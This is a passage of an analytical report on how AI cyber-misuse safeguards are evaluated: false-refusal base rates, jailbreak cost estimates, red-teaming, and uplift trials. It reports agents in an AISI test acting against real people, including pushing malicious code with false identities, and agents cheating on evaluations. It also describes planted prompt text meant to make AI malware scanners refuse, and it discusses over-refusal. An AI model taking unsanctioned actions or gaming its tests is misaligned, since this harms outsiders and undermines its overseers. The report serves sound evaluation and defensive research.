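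Suiche thought the filter reacted to keywords, but he was judging from outside. The complaints also come from people who had run into the problem, so they show that false refusals happened but not how often. DCOD's *Claude Fable 5 d'Anthropic exaspère les experts de la cyber* (2026) reports that Fable handed just under 5% of sessions to the older model. That figure covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If one session in twenty concerned security, the filter could have interrupted nearly all of those sessions and the overall share would still have been below 5%.

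Frequent refusals of ordinary users' requests are poor evidence that a model's safeguards will stop people determined to misuse it. Despite Fable's sensitive filter, Amazon and another researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards within days of its release, according to CyberScoop, and the Trump administration reportedly imposed export controls because of those claims.

### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

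Even a filter with a low false refusal rate can block far more defenders than attackers, because attackers are probably a small minority of the people who ask about security. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 security requests is malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of these while blocking 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious and the filter blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate requests. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is

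99 / (99 + 1,998) ≈ 0.047

or about 5%. The filter stops roughly twenty legitimate requests for every malicious one.

Catching more attackers would barely raise the share of blocked requests that are malicious, since the filter already catches nearly all of them. The false refusal rate matters much more, but it would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% before half of the blocked requests were malicious. The result also depends on the share of all requests that are malicious, which outsiders rarely know. If it were 1 in 100, about a third of the requests blocked by the same filter would be malicious.

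A developer could still defend the filter if blocking an attack prevents more than twenty times the harm that a false refusal causes. This is plausible for a request to build a working exploit for hospital software, but much less so for a question about how an old virus spread. Banning an account after a single blocked request is even harder to defend, because about 95% of the blocks in this example are mistakes, so developers have good reason to look for a pattern first.

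### False refusals that attackers cause

In August 2026, the security company ESET described GuardBreaker, its name for an attempt to trigger a false refusal. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reports that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, placed a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon inside a malicious script. The comment did nothing when the script ran. ESET believes it was meant to make an AI tool checking the script refuse to read further before it reached the malicious code.

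*GuardBreaker* (2026), ESET's own account on WeLiveSecurity, says the group used the script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine to install a program that fetches more malware. Neither account shows that the comment ever stopped a scanner, but its presence suggests that the attackers expected to meet one. *GuardBreaker* adds that other security companies have found similar text in malicious software packages.

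A security tool should treat a refusal halfway through a file as a warning and pass the file on for another kind of check. Juraj Janosik, ESET's vice president for AI, told Markovic that AI analysis needs to be backed by other layers, including running a suspicious program in isolation to see what it does. Most tests of false refusals would miss this weakness because they use requests from honest people, so an evaluator of malware-analysis tools would also need files in which an attacker has planted something alarming.

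### Access for verified defenders

Developers can reduce false refusals by verifying who the user is. An attacker can easily claim authorization in a prompt, so Campbell recommends that the system itself establish authorization. OpenAI's programme for verified defenders lets Astra complete most of the proof-of-concept tasks that its ordinary safeguards prevent. Anthropic initially gave narrower access to Mythos. According to Сизов, it first offered the model in April 2026 to a limited number of companies and organizations through Project Glasswing, which aims to protect critical software and infrastructure. By June it had extended access to hundreds of organizations in 15 countries.

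Verifying someone's identity doesn't establish what they will do with the answer. An employee of a verified company may be dishonest, or an intruder may steal an account. These programmes also favour large organizations. The students in the Scale study, or a volunteer who maintains a free program, might not qualify. A small company might not think of applying until an attack had begun, when it would be too late to wait for approval.

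A developer with such a programme should report a false refusal rate for each level of access, along with how many applicants it turns away.

### Judging the content instead of the stated purpose

Another approach is to ignore what users say about themselves and judge what the answer would do. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose this after finding that three frontier models refused one request and answered another that asked for exactly the same actions. Only the introduction differed. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, rate each request on five properties:

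- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A developer can then turn the ratings into rules. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows a request only if the potential harm is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. The ratings can also separate requests that older classifications group together. Making a program start automatically on a Windows computer is common and fairly easy to detect. Doing the same on a certain kind of network device is rarer, takes more skill and is harder to notice. MITRE ATT&CK puts both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate the second as riskier.

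Some evidence suggests that ratings of this kind track real danger. Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models working proofs of concept and asked them to develop exploits. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with proofs of concept from the highest level of their scale, compared with 15 without them. With proofs of concept from the next level down, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks.

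Experts often disagree about individual cases, though. In the same study, pairs of experts gave a proof of concept the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and about one pair in six disagreed about whether it was safe or risky. Some apparent false refusals are therefore requests that a competent specialist would have refused. Linder and colleagues also had experts rate the requests by hand. They leave open how to automate the rating, which a service with millions of users would need to do.

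Their framework also assesses each request separately, so it can miss an attacker who divides a harmful task into small, innocent-looking parts. A model following a rule that ignores the user's purpose will refuse some professionals whose job is to carry out realistic attacks. Linder and colleagues suggest combining content rules with verified access, so that the answer to a request could depend on the user's level of verification.

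Agents can also inspect the system they have been asked to work on. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) proposes basing the decision to refuse on the real target instead of the user's wording. Its tests record whether an agent investigated the target before deciding, separately from whether it refused. This is promising when the right decision depends on the target, such as whether it is a practice server or a company's live website, but even a careful inspection may not reveal who has permission to test a system.

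### Scoring both kinds of error

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests. Saebo and colleagues use a score that removes this advantage:

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. Under the main definition of risk, a crude rule of explaining every flaw but refusing to write any proof of concept or exploit would score 0.733. Astra came closest to that rule, with a score of 0.724.

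As with Artificial Analysis's index, a single score can hide important differences. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost the same (0.555 and 0.554), but Sol refused every risky request, while Opus 4.8 successfully completed 21.6% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check.

The score also doesn't account for how rare attackers are. The filter in the earlier example, which caught 99% of malicious requests and blocked 2% of legitimate ones, would score 0.97, although about 95% of the requests it blocked were legitimate. To estimate how many defenders a safeguard turns away for each attacker it stops, an evaluator needs both error rates and the share of real requests that are malicious. Only the developer has the traffic data needed to estimate that share.

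## Whether an answered request is useful to an attacker

A refusal rate counts every answer to a harmful request as a failure of the safeguards, but some answers are useless to an attacker. In the web-hacking tests reported in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, the open-weight model Nemotron Super 120B refused only about 3% of tasks in one set-up, but it scored just 2% on a measure that multiplies the share of tasks a model can complete by the share it doesn't refuse. It failed mostly because of basic errors, such as garbled commands to its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was good at the tasks, scored 0% because it refused all of them.

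A model with a high refusal rate may still be useful to attackers. For example, it may refuse to write ransomware but answer the ordinary technical questions that someone writing ransomware would ask.

### The same tasks in malicious and neutral words

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) measured how often models answer such questions and how often the answers are right. The two Cisco researchers wrote 100 narrow tasks based on techniques in MITRE ATT&CK. Each task had one version that stated the attacker's aim openly and another that asked for the help in neutral terms and added technical details, such as the operating system.

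They ran both versions five times on three leading models of 2024. For comparison, they ran 40 cybercrime prompts from HarmBench and a sample of 100 from CyberSecEval 2.

| Share of requests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts answered | 8% | 13% | 34% |
| CyberSecEval 2 prompts answered | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Openly malicious versions answered | 64% | 68% | 81% |
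| Neutral versions answered | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Neutral versions answered correctly | 55% | 52% | 33% |

Gemini complied most often of the three models on every set of openly malicious requests, so a ranking by refusals would have rated it the most dangerous. But it gave the fewest correct answers to the neutral versions. An attacker who asked neutral questions would have got more correct answers from Claude, which refused the most HarmBench prompts.

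Lukošiūtė and Swanda call their results preliminary. Their tasks left out some stages of an attack, including getting into a system and moving from one computer to another. They graded many answers by searching for expected words, which can mark a correct answer wrong. They also concede that some of the neutral requests were not inherently malicious. All three models are now far behind the leading ones, so the 2024 percentages are weak evidence of how accurate a current model would be.

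### Why one model can have several refusal rates

Claude's compliance ranged from 8% to 93%, which reflects differences in what was requested as well as in the wording. The HarmBench prompts are commands to help with an obvious crime, often without specifying a particular system, whereas each neutral request concerns one small technical step.

The two versions of the 100 tasks are a fairer comparison. Claude answered 64% of the malicious versions and 93% of the neutral ones. The neutral versions also contained more technical detail, so some of the 29-point difference may come from that detail rather than the missing statement of intent. Still, the difference is consistent with Campbell and colleagues' finding that student defenders' requests were refused more often when they contained attack terms.

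A neutral request, such as one for help wiping a disk, can come from an attacker who wants to destroy evidence or cause damage, or from someone protecting their privacy before selling a computer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that refusing such requests would often be too strict, so refusals alone can't prevent this kind of misuse.

Claude's 93% is therefore weak evidence that its refusal training failed. It is better evidence of how much help an attacker could get even when the training worked. Account monitoring has a better chance of limiting that help because it covers many requests.

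### A similar test on newer models

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable test of eight newer models. The test used 150 questions from Security StackExchange, a public question-and-answer site. Three experts chose 50 benign questions, 50 ambiguous ones and 50 high-risk ones, which sought help that could directly enable an attack.

On a subset with 25 questions of each kind, the models together fully answered 199 of 200 benign requests, 144 of 200 ambiguous ones and 102 of 200 high-risk ones. The models of 2024 are therefore not the only ones that answer questions an attacker might ask.

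Yang and colleagues also recorded "bounded" answers, which offer some useful help but leave out the operational part. Neither GPT-5.6 Terra nor Claude Opus 4.6 refused any of the 50 ambiguous questions. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 47 full answers, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave 25 full answers and 21 bounded ones, and OpenAI's filters blocked the other four questions. The two models would look much more alike if they were compared only by refusal rate.

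Yang and colleagues judged whether an answer delivered what the user had asked for but didn't test whether it worked, so their study doesn't update the accuracy figures from 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models in the test, did most of the labelling. Experts on the research team reviewed 200 answers and, after discussion, confirmed every label. This is reassuring, though a review by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

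### Running the code

The most direct way to test whether malicious code works is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated system where it can do no damage. But this only works for requests that ask for code. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) combines prompts from several malicious-code tests and uses a panel of five judge models to sort them. The panel classified 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge, so an evaluator who relied on a sandbox would have to leave out more than a quarter of these prompts.

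Evaluators also have to decide what counts as working malware. *MalGEN* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 wrote 400 malware samples, of which only 211 compiled into runnable programs. A test that counted compliance would have recorded 400 safeguard failures. Even 211 may overstate the number of useful programs, since a program can run without doing what its author intended.

The choice of test system can greatly change the result. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* (2025), a security company's account of its own tests, describes scripts meant to detect whether they are running on a virtual machine. Malware often checks for this because analysts use virtual machines to study it. GPT-4's scripts passed 10 of 20 tests on one common kind of virtual machine, 3 of 20 on an Amazon cloud desktop and 18 of 20 on a physical computer.

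The score of 18 out of 20 on the physical computer is weak evidence that the scripts work, because the correct result there was "no" and a script that always returned "no" would have passed all 20 tests. An evaluator who used only that computer would have greatly overestimated the scripts, and one who used only the cloud desktop would have concluded that they were nearly worthless.

In Netskope's preliminary tests, GPT-5 passed 18 of 20 on the same cloud desktop. Broken code hindered attackers who relied on older models, but developers can't count on it as a safeguard in newer ones.

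### Asking experts

Experts can judge explanations and plans that no sandbox can test. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology example in which three specialists rated an Amazon model's responses to 120 sensitive questions without seeing one another's scores. The model refused 17% and partly deflected another 18%. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness.

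Separating accuracy from completeness would help in malware tests too. An accurate answer that omits a step may be enough for a software engineer but useless to a novice. Experts may overrate such an answer because they fill in the missing step without noticing. An average score also doesn't show whether every answer lacked something or some were complete and others nearly empty.

A detailed marking guide can make ratings more consistent. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that Gray Swan used to test Beam, an open-weight model. The guide has five to eight weighted criteria for each of 100 cyber scenarios, including whether the answer contains the necessary code or commands and enough detail about the target to be usable. This is much more informative than checking whether the model refused. But an answer could still score most of the points while missing a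 part it needs to work, and a judge that only reads the text might not notice.

### Comparing answers with a known solution

The easiest method is to write tasks whose solutions the evaluators already know. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, for example, checked answers with word searches. Such a search rejects a correct answer in unexpected words and can accept a wrong answer that mentions the right command. Lukošiūtė and Swanda checked some of their results by hand and found the accuracy reasonable.

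Capture-the-flag challenges largely avoid this problem, since a model is very unlikely to produce the hidden string by accident. But they give no credit for partial success. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova Premier often chose the right approach to a challenge but didn't finish it. It scored nothing in these cases, although a specialist might have been able to complete the work from its plan.

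Safeguards can also lower these scores, as they did in OpenAI's tests of Astra. In one challenge, Amazon's content filter stopped Nova Premier before it produced a working exploit.

Beam's success in Irregular's tests depended heavily on the size of the task. Reflection AI reports average success rates of 43% to 60% across categories of individual tasks, but Beam completed none of the scenarios that required a whole attack. Irregular concluded that the model could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks. Readers need both results to see that Beam could help with some steps of an attack but that a person would still have to connect them.

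### Harmless substitutes

Sometimes a model answers a request without fulfilling it. When Netskope asked GPT-5 for a malicious script, the model returned a "safer" version that did not do what the company had requested. Netskope regards this as a new obstacle for attackers, because they could not rely on the model for an attack with several steps. Netskope describes only one such response, which does not show how common they are.

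With only two labels, this response would probably count as compliance. Yang and colleagues would label it bounded. Reflection AI has a category for "pivoted" answers, which help with a different goal from the one the user asked about. It counts these as successes when the original request was harmful. Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful cyber requests.

It is hard to distinguish a substitute from a partial answer. If Beam attempts a harmful request but leaves out the dangerous details, Reflection AI counts the answer as a failure, even though it may be safe. Beam's 88.9% could therefore understate how often it withheld harmful help.

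People also disagree about these labels. Reflection AI had three people label each of 600 responses and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.6 with all the categories separate and 0.8 when refusals and pivots were merged. Merging makes the score more reliable but hides whether users got a bare refusal or something they could use.

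A model may answer a request for malware with a substitute that is still useful to an attacker. For example, if the model writes nearly all of a malicious program but disables one function, a competent programmer may be able to restore that function. Evaluators should therefore examine what the substitute does and how much work it would save an attacker.

Substitutes can also mislead legitimate users. A company that tests its defences with a script it believes to be malicious may conclude that the defences worked, when the script could not have done harm. A refusal, or a substitute with a clear explanation of what the model had changed, would be less misleading.

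### Counting only harmful answers that work

Evaluators could replace the refusal rate with the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful and working answer:

harmful working rate = compliance rate × share of compliant answers that are harmful and work

This would correct several of the errors described above. Broken code and truly harmless substitutes would no longer count against the safeguards, while a working program would count against them even if the model added a warning. Saebo and colleagues already report something similar for Claude Opus 4.8. The quality score from Li and colleagues was an earlier step in this direction, though it relied on a judge model.

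Both parts of the formula have to come from the same answers. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* calculates its score from task success in one set-up and refusals in another. If a model can complete 60% of tasks and is willing to attempt 60%, multiplying the two gives 36%. But the share it would both attempt and complete could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on which tasks it refuses. Refusals can also change sharply with the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task when the test used bare practice pages under real websites' addresses, but none in a more realistic version.

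The new rate also depends on both the strength of the safeguards and the ability of the model. For example, an old model might answer 20% of harmful requests, with 30% of those answers working, for a rate of 6%. If its successor answers only 10% but 80% of those answers work, the rate rises to 8%. The successor is more useful to attackers even though it refuses more. Developers should publish the refusal rate alongside the new rate so that readers can see both the improvement in refusals and the increase in danger.

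A test that grades one answer per request will underestimate how much a model helps a persistent user, who can report an error and ask the model to fix it. It may overestimate how much the model helps a novice, who might not manage to use even working code. Unless evaluators weight results by severity, a simple keylogger also counts as much as an exploit for hospital software.

The rate also doesn't measure how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. Linder and colleagues point out that answers to technically simple requests may add little to what a user could find by searching the internet. Yang and colleagues took their questions from a public site where many had presumably already been answered, so even a perfect response might give an attacker nothing new. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend measuring how well attackers could do the same tasks without AI, and comparing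 models with the tools attackers already use.

The same harmful working rate could mean very different things, depending on how many of the tasks people can complete without the model. If a model gives working answers to 55% of the tasks, it may add very little when people with a search engine can complete 50% of them, but a great deal when they can complete only 5%.

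## What expert red-teaming shows

Red-team tests can measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, or how much time, skill or money it takes to get harmful help with them on. Better filters would change only the second result.

### What models can do with their safeguards off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

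AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 6. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had never done, so the improvement is probably real.

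According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute normally switched off the developers' cyber classifiers in its cyber tests to find out the most a model could do. The results therefore don't measure how well the safeguards work. They also don't reflect limits on access, so Mythos Preview would have finished just as many runs if Anthropic had released it to everyone.

These tests estimate the most help an attacker could get if every safeguard failed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success establishes only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so the estimate may be too low. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In earlier AISI work, better instructions and tools raised another model's score on a set of cyber tasks by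 nearly ten percentage points.

The estimate may be too high for attacks on real companies. Like OpenAI's simulated networks, this one had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alerts. The agent also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but AISI cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

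Agents can also finish a task in a way the designers didn't intend. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how an agent reached the goal before they treat its score as a measure of skill.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives one reason to doubt such results. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the tests exaggerate what models can do, because attackers had to use GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on and may also have needed time to learn how to use it.

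### What it costs to defeat the safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, has tried to estimate the cost of defeating safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes its tests of four leading models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried every attack on a few harmful requests, then tested the successful ones on larger sets of requests.

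An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it got the model to comply with at least 75% of the requests in one of five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The cost is FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker using its software would spend to find such a jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
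|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For the first two models, the cost is the money spent on the tests divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That calculation is impossible when none are found, so FAR.AI instead estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. For example, if 3 in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a search of 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of finding none. After a search of that size finds none, the true share is therefore probably below 3 in 1,000, and an attacker should expect to pay for at least 333 attempts per success.

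The cost of breaking a model's safeguards ranges from $58 for Grok to more than $14,000, a difference of over two hundredfold. The ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures, which exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so a novice without it might need far more than $58 to break Grok. An expert might spend less than a random search would cost, since 77% of the red-teamer's attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

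*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because it counts attacks that worked in at least one area, and those found by random search tended to work in only one. The announcement puts the cost of breaking Grok at $24 for cyber requests alone.

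"Cyber" covers much more than malware in these tests. Half of the 72 cyber requests are technical and are split evenly among six categories: malware, stolen credentials, data theft, denial of service, network intrusion and privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system than an account should have). The other half openly state a harmful aim, and Timm and colleagues don't break these down by category. So only six requests certainly concern malware. An attack could fail on all six and still pass the 75% threshold, so a universal jailbreak for cyber doesn't prove that the model will write malware.

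Timm and colleagues tested written answers and did not run the models as agents, so their results may not apply to coding agents.

The judge model was strict about calling answers harmful, so it probably undercounted successful attacks. It missed 5 of the 44 cyber answers that people labelled harmful (11.4%) and wrongly flagged none of 92 others. If an attack really worked on 80% of the cyber requests, a judge with these error rates would record about 71%, and the attack would not count as universal.

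### How much expert time it takes

AISI measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how long experts take to find one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

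The safeguards had clearly improved, but the factor of 40 is a rough measure of how much. It comes from one test of each system. The first test was quick because the expert could use a publicly known weakness, while in the second the expert had to develop a new attack. If nobody had published the first weakness, the gap might have been much smaller.

The factor also should not be applied to malware, because AISI often found safeguards outside biology much easier to defeat. One reason is that some filters cover only one kind of misuse. Another is that cybersecurity has many legitimate uses, so developers can't block it as easily as a subject with few.

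FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok also suggests that better safeguards in biology may not carry over to cyber. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, including cyber, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

More capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. Using data from a public red-teaming competition, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work their developers put into the defences.

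The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard gives some idea of whom it would stop. Seven hours of specialist work is little for a state team but a serious obstacle for a novice, who would probably need far longer. However, this figure only measures the effort of finding an attack. Whoever finds one may share it, and others could then use it with little effort until the developer fixed the weakness. Developers should therefore also report how quickly they detect and fix new attacks.

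### What happens when attackers try again

A refusal rate is the average result of single attempts, but an attacker can make many. If a model refuses a share r of attempts, and every attempt is independent of the others, the chance of getting at least one answer in n attempts is

1 − rⁿ

At a refusal rate of 95%, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, the 64% mentioned earlier. At 99%, the chance falls to 18%, and the attacker would need about 100 attempts to get back to 64%. An attacker therefore needs about five times as many attempts at 99% as at 95%, although the two rates look similar.

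Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $2 and one in twenty works, a success costs $40 on average. The expected cost is more informative than a success rate of 5%, which sounds low even when the cost is trivial. FAR.AI's estimates for Grok and Gemini use the same idea.

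Real attempts are not independent, partly because models refuse some requests much more consistently than others. Suppose a model always refuses half of a set of requests and refuses the other half 90% of the time. Its average refusal rate is 95%, but an attacker who picks a request at random and repeats it twenty times has only a 44% chance of an answer, because repetition never works on half of the requests.

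Attackers who change their approach after each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, because they can learn which requests the model answers and concentrate on those. Their first twenty attempts may all fail and the next twenty mostly succeed, so an average over all forty would understate how useful the model had become to them.

Account bans limit how often someone can try. If a developer bans an account after its third refused request, an attacker facing a 95% refusal rate has about a 14% chance of getting an answer before the ban. The attacker might need seven accounts to make twenty attempts. This is a serious obstacle if each account requires proof of identity, but a small one if it requires only an email address. Such a strict rule would also ban many defenders.

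Account bans work best while an attacker is still looking for a way past the safeguards. Someone who already has a reliable method gets few refusals, so the developer has to detect the misuse from the model's answers or from a pattern of activity. Bans don't protect open-weight models, because people can run them privately without an account.

Red-teamers should report whether the developer could ban them during the test. If their accounts were exempt, they may have found attacks that an ordinary user would not have had time to find before being banned. If the developer did ban them, the number of accounts they used is part of the effort the attack required.

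Retrying can also make an unreliable agent dangerous. A model that finishes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent runs. On a real network, a failed run might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can avoid this problem by trying each target once.

### What a failed or successful attack proves

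When testers fail to defeat a safeguard, the result depends on their skill, their time and the methods they tried. FAR.AI did not break GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a particular model's responses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak had gotten that model to help with cyberattacks. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Later, in February 2026, it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

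FAR.AI warns that its failure to break a model does not certify the model as secure. Its threshold, an attack that works on 75% of all cyber requests, is also higher than many attackers need. Someone who wants a single program might get it with a method that works on 40% of requests, and that method would leave the model with a perfect score on the leaderboard.

Results for Claude Opus 4.8 depended heavily on which requests the testers chose. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but in tests by Saebo and colleagues it answered some requests for exploits even though the testers made no attempt to get past its safeguards. FAR.AI, like Artificial Analysis, chose requests with little or no legitimate use, whereas security testers as well as attackers might need exploits for known flaws.

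Failing to find a universal jailbreak is much stronger evidence for a safeguard when several specialist teams have spent weeks trying than when one person has spent an afternoon. A report that a safeguard survived testing should therefore state how many people attacked it, how experienced they were, how long they had and whether they were still making progress when they stopped.

A successful attack is firmer evidence because it proves that someone can get past the safeguards, though the answers may not help anyone. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or raised anyone's chance of success. AISI found that the systems it had broken answered nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards, so developers can't count on an attack to make the model less competent.

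The model that is easiest to break isn't necessarily the most dangerous. FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole field depends greatly on the weakest safeguards, because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another. This argument is convincing for a simple task that every leading model can do, but less so for a long attack that only the strongest model can complete, since an attacker would gain little by breaking a weaker one.

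### When test agents acted on real systems

Testing with safeguards off can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on July 28 AISI discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had also acted against real people and organizations.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5, a later version of Anthropic's model, took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

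AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI acknowledges that these choices partly enabled the behaviour but doesn't think they fully explain it, since some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

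The figures are a poor guide to how often a public model would do the same. AISI tested configurations that ordinary customers could not buy. Mythos 5's 9 runs out of 43 are also not 9 independent cases, because one agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and used.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem through general monitoring three days after the first of these actions. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The institute stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It also began adding tighter network controls and monitoring designed to block forbidden actions as they happen. On October 1, it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

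Stricter controls may make new capability results harder to compare with old ones. An agent that can no longer download a tool from the internet may fail a task it would once have completed, even though the model is no weaker. AISI says it wants to keep the tests realistic while limiting what agents can access.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations let evaluators study such behaviour without putting outsiders at risk.

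## What uplift means and how a trial measures it

Red-teamers can find out what help a model gives and how hard it is to get, but their results don't establish whether a less skilled person would succeed at an attack because of that help. An uplift trial can test this if researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. If participants could choose, those who picked the model might be more skilled or motivated, and might have done better even without it.

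### Uplift and uplift prevented

Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed without the model, pₛ the share who succeed with the safeguarded model and pₕ the share who succeed with the helpful-only model. Then

uplift from the public product = pₛ − p₀

uplift prevented by the safeguards = pₕ − pₛ

Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model, 8% with the public, safeguarded model and 25% with the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. The safeguarded model raises the success rate by 3 percentage points and the helpful-only model raises it by 20, so the safeguards prevent 17 points, or 85% of the uplift the model could have given.

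Researchers also express uplift as a ratio. In this example, people are 1.6 times as likely to succeed with the safeguarded model and five times as likely with the helpful-only one. Ratios can sound alarming when success is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold, but it means only three more successes per 1,000 people. Developers should publish the underlying success rates so that readers can calculate both the ratio and the difference.

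Uplift can be negative if a model misleads people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the word implies an improvement, and that organizations disagree about its meaning. The research organization RAND counts any rise in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while AISI uses the term for help with real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for differences in performance between model versions. In OpenAI's sense, "no uplift" could describe a new model that is as dangerous as the previous one.

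### Why two groups are not enough

Suppose a developer finds that 5% of people succeed without AI and 8% succeed with the safeguarded model. The small difference could mean that the model is weak or that the safeguards are effective. If 9% would have succeeded with the helpful-only version, the safeguards lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, but if 25% would have, they lowered it by 17 points.

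A trial with two groups gives the same result for the weak model and the strong one. But an attacker who got past the safeguards would gain little more from the weak model, while the strong one could make them five times as likely to succeed. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a third group that uses the helpful-only model.

Some trials leave out the safeguarded model. Anthropic removed the safeguards in several trials of bioweapons planning to measure the most that Claude could do. This design estimates the danger if the safeguards fail completely, but not how much of that danger the safeguards prevent.

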